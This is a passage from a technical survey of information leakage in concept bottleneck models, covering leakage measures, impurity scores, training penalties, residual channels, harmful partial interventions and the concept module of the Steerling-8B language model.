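*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ Λ ≤ *I*(*U*; *Y*).

The upper bound holds because the units can carry information about *Y* only by carrying information about *U*. Leakage equals the lower bound if the units always take the same values for the same input. Leakage can be higher if the units are noisy, because the full definition lets the predictor average over the noise.

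If the two classes in the sprite experiment were equally common, *Y* contained 1 bit of information. An accuracy of 90 percent leaves at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the units carried at least 0.53 bits about *Y*. The same calculation for the digits, with 64 percent accuracy, gives a minimum of 0.06 bits.

In the 2023 preprint, Marconato and colleagues also conclude that if leakage is zero, the units contain no information about *U*. This step misapplies the data-processing inequality, which states that processing a quantity cannot add information to it. They take the inequality to imply that *I*(*M*; *Y*) ≥ *I*(*M*; *U*). But *Y* comes from *U*, so the units cannot carry more information about *Y* than about *U*, which means that *I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *U*).

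Suppose a unit records a sprite's vertical position exactly, while *Y* depends only on its horizontal position, and the two positions vary independently. Leakage about *Y* is zero, but with 32 equally likely vertical positions the unit holds 5 bits of information about *U*. The version Marconato and colleagues published in *Entropy* contains the same mistake.

Their proof of the converse does not depend on this step. If the units contain no information about *U*, they leak nothing about any answer that depends on *U* alone. Showing that they contain no such information requires finding zero leakage about *U* as a whole, because testing each outside factor separately can miss information about the factors in combination. For example, a unit that is 1 when the sprite is in the top left or bottom right quarter, and 0 otherwise, reveals nothing about either coordinate by itself but 1 bit about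 the two together.

A concept's unit may also contain information about another named concept, beyond what the first concept's true label provides. This is called inter-concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues prove that it does not occur in an aligned representation of concepts that can be changed independently.

Task leakage is the information that the units *M* carry about the answer *Y* beyond what the true concept labels *C* reveal, written *I*(*M*; *Y* | *C*). A CBM that is more accurate than the true labels allow must have some task leakage.

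Almudévar and colleagues measure leakage about an unlabelled factor *N* in a similar way. They train one classifier to predict *N* from the concept labels and another to predict it from the labels and the units. The difference between their losses estimates *I*(*N*; *M* | *C*), and dividing this difference by the total uncertainty about *N* gives a percentage. The measurement requires labels for *N* at test time, though training did not use them.

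### Oracle and niche impurity

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023), propose two scores for inter-concept leakage. The oracle impurity score (OIS) looks at one unit at a time. For each pair, one trains a flexible classifier to predict concept *j* from unit *i*, and records its AUROC in a table π. A second table, π*, contains the results of predicting concept *j* from the true label of concept *i*. For *k* concepts,

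OIS = (2/*k*)‖π − π*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose "large" and "right" are independent and both have labels. The score for "large" also reveals the side, as in the table, while the score for "right" is clean. The unit for "large" then predicts "right" with an AUROC of 1, where its true label would give 0.5. The other three entries match those for the true labels, so the OIS is 0.5. If the two concepts agreed in 80 percent of images, the true label would give an AUROC of 0.8, and the OIS would be only 0.2. A high OIS can also mean that a unit predicts its own concept poorly, so the tables are worth checking as well as the total.

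The niche impurity score (NIS) measures concept information spread over several units. For each concept, one removes every unit whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold, then measures how well the remaining units together predict the concept. The score is the average AUROC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that the remaining units predict no better than guessing.

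To test the scores, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two artificial representations of five mildly correlated yes-or-no concepts. The pure representation gave each concept a random number between 0.95 and 1 if it was present, or between 0 and 0.05 if absent. For the impure representation, they divided each of those ranges into 16 slices and used the choice of slice to encode the other four concepts.

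| | Pure | Impure |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity | 0.047 | 0.226 |
| Niche impurity | 0.663 | 0.724 |
| Disentanglement | 0.9999 | 0.9950 |

The disentanglement score from the previous section barely changes because each concept still has a unit that predicts it perfectly. A classifier that can use all the units therefore gains nothing from the information about that concept in the other units.

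The new scores also have limits. With these correlations, a classifier that could read every slice would have produced an OIS of about 0.75, so the classifier actually used found only part of the leakage. The NIS was well above 0.5 even for the pure representation, probably because the score does not subtract the information the true labels contain about one another.

Neither score directly measures leakage about unlabelled factors, though both can sometimes expose it. In one experiment, the researchers gave each class of sprite its own background colour in 75 percent of the training images. On images without those colours, the trained CBM still predicted the concepts well but often got the class wrong, and both impurity scores were high. The scores could reflect leakage about the background because its colour depended on the class, which depended on the named concepts.

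The impurity scores also matched how well corrections worked. A CBM that used log-odds and one that used probabilities had similar accuracy on sprites, but the log-odds model had higher impurity. Correcting randomly chosen concepts made the log-odds model's answers worse and improved the probability model's answers.

### Two explanations of leakage

One explanation is that a yes-or-no concept needs only one bit, while a continuous score can hold many more. Havasi and colleagues (2022) gave the example of telling cats from dogs by whether they have fur and a tail. The true labels don't help, since both animals normally have both, but scores such as 0.97 and 0.99 might still separate them. The 16 slices show how much extra information a score can hold, and the higher impurity of log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, fits this explanation.

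Marconato and colleagues argue that leakage instead comes from a failure to separate named factors from other factors. If the fur and tail units depended only on fur and tail, they could not distinguish cats from dogs, however precise their values were. This account also explains the sprite experiment, where the problem began when a factor that had been almost constant started to vary.

The first explanation identifies a way for outside information to get through. The second is more general but nearly restates the definition of leakage, since any unit that carries outside information has failed to exclude it. Neither accounts for why training leads units to carry that information. Almudévar and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the concept loss requires each unit to contain its concept but doesn't require it to exclude anything else, so a unit could encode the entire input and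 still meet the requirement. When the named concepts don't determine the answer, joint training also favors units that carry more information.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the spare room, but rounded scores can still leak information through their mistakes. Suppose half the sprites are on each side, and a unit is always right for those on the left but wrong for 10 percent of those on the right. The unit is 95 percent accurate overall, and each mistake reveals the sprite's side to anyone who knows the true label. With 20 such units making independent mistakes, at least one would be wrong for 88 percent of the sprites on the right. Galliamov and colleagues note that the 2021 papers found leakage in both continuous and rounded scores.

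### Hard concepts

Rounding the concept predictions still removes most of their capacity to carry extra information, because the label predictor *f* in a hard CBM receives only zeros and ones. Some hard CBMs predict the concepts one after another, so each prediction can depend on the earlier ones and the model can represent correlations between concepts.

Galliamov and colleagues measured how using hard concept scores instead of continuous ones affects accuracy on CUB, a set of bird photographs. With joint training, the model identified the species 70.8 percent of the time using continuous scores and 65.0 percent using hard ones. With independent training, the figures were 63.9 and 64.4 percent, respectively. All four models predicted the concepts with 95.6 percent accuracy, so concept accuracy does not explain the advantage of continuous scores under joint training. The advantage may come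 from leakage or from legitimate uncertainty. *f* can learn to rely less on a concept with a score of 0.6, but not if it is trained only on true labels, because it then never sees such scores during training.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

GlanceNets, the models Marconato and colleagues proposed, reject inputs that look unlike the training data. Besides the concept units, a GlanceNet has extra units that help reconstruct the image but do not feed into the answer. Each class has a typical point in the space of the units. The model rejects an input if its encoding is too far from every such point or if its reconstruction is too poor. The researchers set the thresholds so that 95 percent of the training examples pass.

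Rejection cut leakage from about 30 percent to 2 percent on the digits and from 98 percent to almost nothing on the sprites, but it did not make the units any cleaner. The researchers counted each rejection as a random guess, and the model rejected about 85 percent of the digit test images. Even if leakage had stayed at 30 percent on the images the model accepted, the overall figure would have fallen to about 4.5 percent, so most of the improvement on the digits came from refusing to answer.

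In the sprite experiment, a GlanceNet without rejection leaked more than the ordinary CBM (98 percent compared with 80 percent), although GlanceNets had been better aligned on ordinary sprite images. Good separation on familiar data thus gives little protection on unfamiliar data. Rejection is a sensible safeguard for a model that may receive unfamiliar data, although it also causes the model to refuse some familiar inputs. It does not reduce leakage that joint training has built into the scores for ordinary inputs.

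### Penalising extra information

A more direct remedy is to add the missing requirement to the training objective. Almudévar and colleagues give each yes-or-no concept two target values, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. They add random noise with variance one to each unit and penalise the distance between the unit's average value, *m*, and its target, *t*. Up to a constant, the new objective is

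*L*(answer) + β*L*(concepts) + γ Σ (*m* − *t*)²,

where β and γ set the strengths of the last two terms. The penalty pulls all images with the same concept label towards the same value, and the noise hides the small differences that remain.

This also limits the leakage in each unit. For noise with variance one, the average of (*m* − *t*)²/2, converted from natural units to bits, is an upper limit on the information the unit carries beyond its own label. If the targets were 3 for large sprites and −3 for small ones, and a unit shifted its value up by 0.5 for sprites on the left and down by 0.5 for those on the right, it could carry at most 0.18 bits about the side. Without noise, the same shift would carry the full bit needed to identify the side.

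The researchers tested the penalty on datasets from which they had withheld some concepts. MPI3D shows objects held by a robotic arm, and Shapes3D shows simple scenes. In both, the task was to identify the object's shape from concepts that barely predict it. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. In each table cell, the first number is how much of the uncertainty about task-related withheld factors the units removed, and the second is the accuracy of the answer, both in percent.

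| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |
| Weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Medium penalty | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
| Strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

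On the first two datasets, most of the ordinary CBM's accuracy came from task leakage, and that part of the accuracy disappeared when either rounding or a strong penalty blocked the leak. Rounding left the first number almost unchanged because it happens after the units produce their scores, so the unrounded scores still contain leaked task information. The strong penalty removed the leakage from the units themselves.

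The first number can also understate leakage. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D it is only 2.5 percent, but the model still identifies the shape every time, so the units must carry complete information about shape. The measure misses this because it covers the withheld floor and wall colours, and shape is what the model predicts, not a withheld factor. Anyone using such a measure should also compare the model's accuracy with the accuracy the true labels allow.

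The penalty barely reduced leakage on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that highly varied data may need a more capable network. Prediction errors are another likely reason, since the units predicted only about 85 percent of the concept labels correctly, and even a perfectly rounded unit leaks when its errors depend on the image. On CUB, the reduction was about as large as the variation between runs.

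The penalty worked much better on factors unrelated to the task. An ordinary CBM's units removed 7.4 percent of the uncertainty about such a factor on MPI3D and 20.6 percent on Shapes3D, and even the weak penalty reduced both figures to zero. The penalty lowered concept accuracy by at most half a percentage point on the three datasets with natural photographs.

Corrections became more reliable too. In an ordinary CBM, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. This did not happen in hard models, and corrections generally helped models with a weak or medium penalty the most. On a dataset of animal photographs where every model leaked little, the methods performed almost equally well.

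Galliamov and colleagues use a broader penalty, on all the information that the scores carry about the input. Because the scores depend only on the input *X*, this information splits into two parts:

*I*(*X*; *M*) = *I*(*C*; *M*) + *I*(*X*; *M* | *C*).

The first part is information about the true concepts, which the scores should contain, and the second is leakage. Penalising the sum discourages both, so the method relies on the concept loss to preserve the first. The researchers propose two ways to approximate the penalty, both of which can be added to existing CBMs without changing the architecture.

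The penalty often improved accuracy in their tests. On CUB, it added between 0.4 and 4.7 percentage points across seven kinds of CBM. On another dataset, aPY, it raised the accuracy of a jointly trained CBM with continuous scores from 79.7 to as much as 86.0 percent, close to the 86.6 percent of a model with no concepts. On the animal photographs, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 0.3. The researchers also report less leakage, but the accuracy gains aren't evidence of this, since leakage can also raise accuracy. These gains are compatible with the sharp losses that Almudévar and colleagues found, because Almudévar's team had deliberately withheld concepts that the task needed.

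How strong a penalty to use depends on how much accuracy a user will give up for clean scores, unless the extra information can go into a separate channel. The leaked factors usually have no labels, so users need a substitute measure of leakage. Across the models that Almudévar and colleagues compared, the oracle impurity score gave much the same ranking as leakage about withheld factors, with rank correlations from 0.66 to 0.90 on five datasets. Disentanglement matched the leakage ranking less consistently. But several of the models differed only in the strength of a penalty that suppresses both kinds of leakage, so the oracle score may be less informative for models trained in other ways.

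## Keeping the remaining information in a separate channel

Removing leakage lowers accuracy when the named concepts do not determine the answer. The alternative is to put the extra information in a residual channel, a part of the model reserved for whatever the named concepts do not cover.

### Incomplete concept sets

A set of concepts *C* is incomplete for an answer *Y* if the input *X* holds information about the answer that the concepts lack, that is, if *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) > 0. Suppose a model must sort sprites into four equally common classes by size (large or small) and position (left or right), but only size has labels. Identifying the class takes 2 bits and size supplies one, so a strict bottleneck, which predicts the class from size alone, can be right at most half the time.

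*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept sets are normally incomplete outside benchmarks, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. Getting concepts from a large pretrained model has not solved the problem, since the resulting CBMs still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. The usual version of the bird dataset CUB hides the problem because it gives each species a unique profile of 112 attributes, so the attributes are enough to identify the species. With only 22 attributes, an independently trained CBM identified the species correctly 47.6 percent of the time.

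The loss is much greater for language. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. The model that predicted each token from the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) of an ordinary model of similar size.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) try to recover accuracy without a residual channel by training the CBM to imitate an unrestricted classifier. This can teach the model to use its concept scores better, but it cannot add information that the scores lack.

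A bottleneck may also contain an unintended bypass. In many recent concept bottleneck models (CBMs), the concept layer and the answer layer are both linear, so together they form a single linear map from the activations to the answer. Such models classified photographs with more than 85 percent accuracy when their "concepts" were random strings of letters. With an explicit residual channel, users can at least see where the unnamed information enters.

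### Stopping the residual from taking over

With a residual channel, the label predictor *f*(*c*, *r*) takes both the concept scores *c* and a second input *r*. Mahinpei and colleagues described a hybrid CBM in 2021 that places units not assigned to any concept beside the concept units. Other designs add a second predictor's output to that of the concept-based predictor, or replace each concept's single unit with a vector that can also carry other information.

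In the four-class example, the residual should learn which side the sprite is on, but the ordinary training loss does not stop it from learning size as well. *f* can then predict the class from the residual alone, in which case a user who corrects "large" to "small" does not change the prediction.

One remedy is to drop the residual at random. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) switches off the whole channel with probability *p* during training, so the average loss is

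(1 − *p*) *L*(concepts and residual) + *p* *L*(concepts only).

The second term trains *f* to get as much as it can from the concepts. Users can also switch the channel off afterwards to get an answer based on concepts alone. In the paper's tests, the channel mainly helped with classes that the concepts could not predict. But dropping the residual does not prevent it from copying a concept, and *f* may still rely on the copy whenever the channel is on.

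Orthogonality penalties directly discourage copying concepts into the residual channel. If size and side are independent and each is +1 or −1, a residual unit that holds side + *a* × size has a covariance of *a* with size, and penalising the squared covariance pushes *a* towards zero. The penalty detects only linear copies. If size took the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, a unit holding its square would have no covariance with size but would still show which sprites were medium-sized. When the factors are correlated, the penalty also discourages units that each hold a single factor, because those units are then correlated too.

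Barbiero and colleagues block gradients instead. Suppose the model adds a concept-based score *F*(*c*) to a residual score *r*(*x*). In joint training, a residual that quickly fits the answer leaves little error for *F* to learn from. The researchers therefore train *F* on its own loss, *L*(*F*(*c*), *y*), and train the residual on

*L*(sg[*F*(*c*)] + *r*(*x*), *y*),

where sg means that training treats the term in brackets as a constant. *F* then learns exactly what it would have learned without a residual, a property the researchers call isolation. Switching off the residual recovers the strict model.

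They also want consistency, which means that correcting a concept should change the full model's score by the same amount as the strict model's score. A residual that only adds a term computed from the input satisfies this automatically, but a correction may still have little effect on the answer. Suppose *F* gives log-odds of 0.25 that an object is an apple, and correcting "round" lowers them by 0.5. The strict model's probability for "apple" falls from 56 to 44 percent, which reverses its answer. If the residual adds 4 to the log-odds, the same correction lowers the probability only from 98.6 to 97.7 percent.

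In the experiment with simple stories, adding any residual closed most of the perplexity gap, and the model with the isolated residual had the lowest perplexity of the interpretable models. An unconstrained residual reduced the average effect of changing a concept to about a third of its size in the strict model. The isolated residual kept about twice as much of the effect as the unconstrained one, and the effect was the same whether the residual was on or off. All the models predicted the concepts accurately, so measuring concept accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

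Isolation protects the concept-based part, but the residual is still free to encode the named concepts again. Barbiero and colleagues attribute the low perplexity to this freedom. The method is therefore better for building a reliable concept-based model inside a more accurate one than for using the residual to study what the concepts leave out.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage rather than eliminate it, because an accurate model of an incomplete task must use information that no clean representation of the concepts contains. Espinosa Zarlenga also counts a residual channel as leakage, and calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions.

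- **Sufficiency.** The residual *R* holds all the information about the answer that the concepts lack: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*).
- **Localisation.** The part of the representation that a correction changes holds what its concept contributes to the answer. For concept *i*, *I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | everything else in the representation) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | the other concepts), where *C̄*ᵢ is the part that changes.

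In the four-class example, a residual that encodes only the side meets both conditions, because the residual supplies one bit and the size unit supplies the other. If the residual also encodes size, sufficiency still holds but localisation fails, because the size unit adds nothing to the residual.

To encourage benign leakage, the paper adds a loss on fully corrected concepts. During training, the model replaces every concept score with its true label, keeps the residual, and pays a penalty for wrong answers:

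*L*(int) = E[*L*(*f*(*c*, *r*(*x*)), *y*)].

A short proof connects this loss to sufficiency. If *f* is flexible enough, the smallest loss it can reach is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing both inputs,

*H*(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*).

The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss maximises the second. The proof assumes that corrections are already localised.

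The paper hypothesises that localisation occurs because *f* already receives the true size in this loss, so encoding size again in the residual doesn't reduce the loss, and networks tend to learn the simpler of two equally good solutions. In one test, Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 units in an ordinary bird classifier and overwrote them with concept labels during training, without using a loss to train them to predict the concepts. The units still learned to predict the concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the classifier's answers.

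The main test used the bird images with 22 concepts. A hybrid CBM with 500 free units, trained with a strong weight on the new loss, classified species with 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for the strict model. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939. Correcting concepts also improved the hybrid's accuracy, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the strict model with every concept corrected.

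To see whether the two models used the concepts in similar ways, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units that each model weighted most heavily when scoring a species. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five. Two strict models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the strict model. The new loss therefore made the hybrid's largest weights more like those of a strict model.

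However, the five largest weights do not show how much the other units contribute in total. If all units were independent and had variance one, five concept units with weights of 1 would contribute 5 to the variance of a species' score, as would 500 free units with weights of 0.1. The hybrid's concept scores are no better than the strict model's, so its extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come largely from its free units.

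### Objections to an unnamed channel

The first argument against residual channels is that users can no longer work out the model's answer from its named concepts alone. When a strict model misidentifies a bird, its 22 concept scores fully explain the mistake, because anyone with the weights can recompute the answer from them. Recomputing the hybrid's answer also requires its 500 unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when a strict model's concepts are incomplete, they don't fully explain its predictions either. But the missing concepts are needed only to explain the right answer, since the strict model computed its own answer without them.

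The paper also calls most claims that leakage harms interpretability unfalsifiable, because those claims rarely define interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, provide a testable requirement that a model's output should stay the same when an input changes but its concepts do not. A model fails this test whenever its residual affects the answer. Even their isolated design is guaranteed to pass only when its residual is turned off.

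Espinosa Zarlenga's better, more practical argument is that a partial explanation may be worth accepting because a hybrid offers the same concept scores as a strict model, responds to corrections, and is right much more often. This is persuasive when an expert and a model work together on individual cases, but less so for an audit, which checks whether the model relies on anything it should not.

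Safety is the most serious concern. In the earlier X-ray example, a model's residual could learn to detect the chest tube instead of the collapsed lung. The model might then score every concept correctly and diagnose accurately on hospital data, yet it would fail on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A strict bottleneck with clean scores could not use this shortcut unless the tube were a named concept. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it is legitimate to worry about shortcuts and about corrections that stop working on unfamiliar data, but treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to refute the safety claims. The bird test does not address these claims because it used familiar data.

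### Corrections that make the answer worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee a better answer when a user corrects a concept.

Their proof uses a known concept *C* and an unnamed factor *U*, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. With one choice of scale, the label is *Y* = *C* + 10*U*. The residual stores 0 if the model's prediction of *C* equals *U* and 1 if they differ, so the label predictor needs both the residual and the predicted concept to work out *U*.

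Suppose *C* is 1 and *U* is 0, so the right answer is 1, but the model predicts that *C* is 0. The prediction matches *U*, so the residual is 0. The label predictor infers that *U* is 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. A user then corrects the concept to 1, but the residual stays at 0. The label predictor therefore infers that *U* matches the corrected value of 1 and outputs 11, an error of 10.

If the model mispredicts *C* one percent of the time, correcting its prediction raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly in this example, and the residual provides 0.92 of the 1 bit that the concept lacks. By the theorem, the harm can be arbitrarily large even when sufficiency fails by an arbitrarily small amount.

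The harm in the theorem grows without limit only because the proof makes the answer depend more and more on *U*. Relative to the variance of the answer, the harm is always less than four times the rate of concept errors, or about 4 percent in the example. The loss on fully corrected concepts would also penalise this arrangement, because the example has only one concept, so correcting it is a full correction. The theorem therefore applies to the two conditions and not to the training method. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that benign leakage alone does not make a model respond well to corrections, because the response also depends on the label predictor.

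Partial corrections matter more in practice, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and a user will usually check only a few. The loss on fully corrected concepts does not directly train the model for partial corrections, where some scores are true labels and others are still predictions. Such combinations may never have occurred in training, particularly when the residual still reflects the uncorrected concept scores.

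Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss, which penalises the model whenever correcting one more concept makes the answer worse. If ℓ(*S*) is the loss on an example after correcting the set of concepts *S*, the penalty for also correcting concept *i* is

max(ℓ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − ℓ(*S*), 0).

Training samples these steps at random, from the first correction to the last. It also blocks the gradient to the concept predictions, so the model can reduce the penalty only by adapting the residual and the label predictor.

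The first test of the two losses used artificial data with five known concepts, few enough to try all 120 orders of correction. Without either loss, 84 percent of the orders gave worse results at some point than making no corrections. This harm was more common when unknown concepts mattered more to the answer. The loss on fully corrected concepts mainly improved the results after all five corrections, while the monotonic loss mainly reduced harm before that point.

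On the bird images, the researchers trained models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and sampled 512 orders for correcting the concepts in each set. Without the new losses, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the loss on fully corrected concepts, correcting all 50 lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2 percent of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the monotonic loss reduced that figure to 51.4 percent and cut the average size of the worst harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

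Task accuracy stayed at about 78 percent throughout. The concept predictions got slightly worse, with the mean squared error rising from 0.141 to 0.156 with the first loss and to 0.146 with both losses. About half the orders are still harmful, but the average harm is now so small that its decrease is more informative than the number of harmful orders. All these figures are averages over images, so a correction that helps on average can still worsen the model's prediction for a particular bird.

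Another approach is to update the residual when a user corrects a concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the concept scores and residual scores as jointly Gaussian and learn how they vary together. After a correction, the average residual score moves from μᵣ to

μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹(*z* − μ꜀),

where *z* holds the corrected concept scores, μ꜀ the predicted ones, and the two Σ matrices the covariances. With one concept of variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the residual, lowering the concept score by 3 lowers the residual score by 1.5.

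This works only if the residual depends on the concepts, which an orthogonality penalty is meant to prevent. Marcou and colleagues want a residual that is related to the concepts but does not duplicate them. They tested the model on incomplete versions of the bird dataset (22 concepts) and an animal dataset (9 concepts). It was more accurate than the competing models and still responded well to corrections. They measured average accuracy as the share of corrected concepts grew, which does not show how often a single correction does harm.

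### Known and unknown concepts in Steerling-8B

In August 2026, Guide Labs applied these ideas to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe this model, Steerling-8B, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Just before its output layer, a concept module splits each activation vector *h* into three parts:

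*h* = *k* + *u* + ε.

- The known part, *k*, is a weighted sum of learned directions for about 33,000 named concepts.
- The unknown part, *u*, is a similar sum for about 101,000 features without names.
- The residual, ε, is whatever the first two parts fail to reconstruct.

Because the output layer is linear, the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of one contribution from each part. This does not show that the model relies on its concepts. The residual is defined as *h* − *k* − *u*, so the three parts add up to *h* for any choice of *k* and *u*, even a meaningless one. Whether the split is meaningful depends on how training shapes the parts.

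The known part learns from labels that another model, the annotator, assigned to about 11 billion chunks of text. Each label indicates only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the known part's probabilities for that concept at each token, *k*ₜ, are combined into a probability for the whole chunk, 1 − Π(1 − *k*ₜ). This is high if any *k*ₜ is high. The unknown part learns to reconstruct what remains of *h* after subtracting the labelled concepts.

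Three further measures help each part serve its intended role. Early in training, the model usually receives the true known part instead of its own prediction, which limits leakage much as independent training does in a CBM. A penalty on the covariance between *k* and *u* discourages duplication of known concepts in the unknown part. Randomly dropping the residual, at a rate of 10 percent at first and 30 percent later, discourages reliance on it.

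### How well the parts separate

Madsen and colleagues track four scores. Concept loss is the error in predicting the labels, and independence loss is the squared covariance between *k* and *u*, for which lower is better. Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from the known and unknown parts, ignoring signs:

(|from *k*| + |from *u*|) / (|from *k*| + |from *u*| + |from ε|).

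For alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name.

They trained smaller models over a thousandfold range of computing power and fitted curves to the scores. All four scores improved with scale, both in diffusion models like Steerling-8B and in ordinary models that predict the next token. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with the number of parameters, and alignment mainly with the amount of text. The table compares forecasts from the small models with the results for Steerling-8B after its main training and after a shorter second stage.

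| Score | Forecast from computing power | Forecast from parameters and text | After main training | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.91 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 3.77 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the large model's independence loss was lower than the first forecast. However, it was two and a half times the second forecast, which came from a curve that fitted the small models more closely. The general trend is encouraging, but results from the small models did not reliably predict how well the large one would separate its parts.

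The scores need careful interpretation. Independence loss detects only linear dependence, and the formula does not divide by the variances of the two parts. Halving the magnitude of *u* would therefore cut the loss to a quarter without changing what *u* encodes, which makes comparisons between models of different sizes uncertain. Concept contribution counts the unknown part as well as the known one, so a value of 0.876 does not mean that named concepts account for 88 percent of a prediction. The low concept loss is also hard to judge, because each chunk contains very few of the concepts. If each chunk contained ten of the 33,000 concepts, a predictor that gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.003.

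Separation also got worse in the final third of the main training, when independence loss rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the growing share of masked text and the model's increasing reliance on its own concept predictions. In the second stage they also penalised covariance between the residual and the known part, and the loss between *k* and *u* fell by 19 percent. The overlap grew again when they trained the model to follow instructions, and they could not establish why. Because a model can lose some of its separation from one stage to the next, the tests need repeating after each stage.

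Barbiero and colleagues tested independently whether the model's predictions depend on its named concepts. They measured how small changes in the input affect both the concepts and the vector that goes to the output layer. The 500 or so most active named concepts, about 1.5 percent of the total, accounted for nearly all of the vector's sensitivity. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because enough directions of any kind will span the space in which a vector varies. A comparison with 500 random features computed from the same vector would show how much of the result is due to the concepts. When Barbiero and colleagues kept only the 16 strongest concepts, predictions depended on just those 16, but performance suffered.

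After the main training, about a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond when they added a concept's direction to its activations. The steering score rose from 1.02 to 1.15, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the model before this additional training. Like many evaluations of steering, this score doesn't measure changes in other concepts.

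### The cost in performance

The best evidence on the loss penalty from adding the concept module comes from the smaller models, because Madsen and colleagues trained each type with and without it. As computing power *N* grows, the lowest achievable loss falls roughly in proportion to *N* raised to a negative power. Adding the module changed that power from −0.060 to −0.070 in ordinary models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in diffusion models. The loss therefore fell slightly faster with the module, and the penalty did not grow with scale.

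Part of this apparent advantage arises because the module puts smaller models at a disadvantage. The list of concepts is the same at every size, so the module takes up about 89 percent of the parameters in a model with 10 million and only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the curves steeper than they would otherwise be. They did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without the module, so how much it reduces performance at that size is uncertain.

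Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged 57.8 percent. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6 percent on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaging 45.4 percent. Differences in data and computing power could explain much of both gaps.

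Removing the residual would force every prediction through the known and unknown parts and raise concept contribution to 1 by definition. Madsen and colleagues tried this, but the model lost so much capability that they kept the residual. Even with about 134,000 concepts and features, the model needed a channel for information that none of them captured.

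## Finding task-relevant factors that people have not named

A factor left over after extraction may be a nuisance, a concept missing from the list, or something people cannot readily grasp. Users can usually ignore a nuisance, and they can add a missing concept to the list. They can still record when a hard-to-grasp factor is active and what it changes.

### Sorting what remains

To check whether the remainder matters, one can first train two predictors of the true answer, one on the named concepts and one on the concepts plus the remainder, and compare their losses on new examples. If the second does no better, the remainder is probably a nuisance for this task. The model may still use it, so one should also swap in the remainder from another input with the same concepts and see whether the model's answer changes. A remainder that improves accuracy can also be a shortcut, like the chest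 tube in the X-ray example, so the new examples should include cases without the features that usually accompany the true answer.

If the remainder matters, the next step is to check whether existing words describe it. People look at examples with high or low readings along a leftover direction, propose a name, and use the name to predict the readings on unseen examples. If the predictions are good, the concept was only missing from the list. Otherwise, one can try to teach people the factor from examples. If that fails too, the factor is probably hard to grasp, at least for those people with those examples and that much time, though no experiment can show that nobody could ever learn it.

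### Concept frustration

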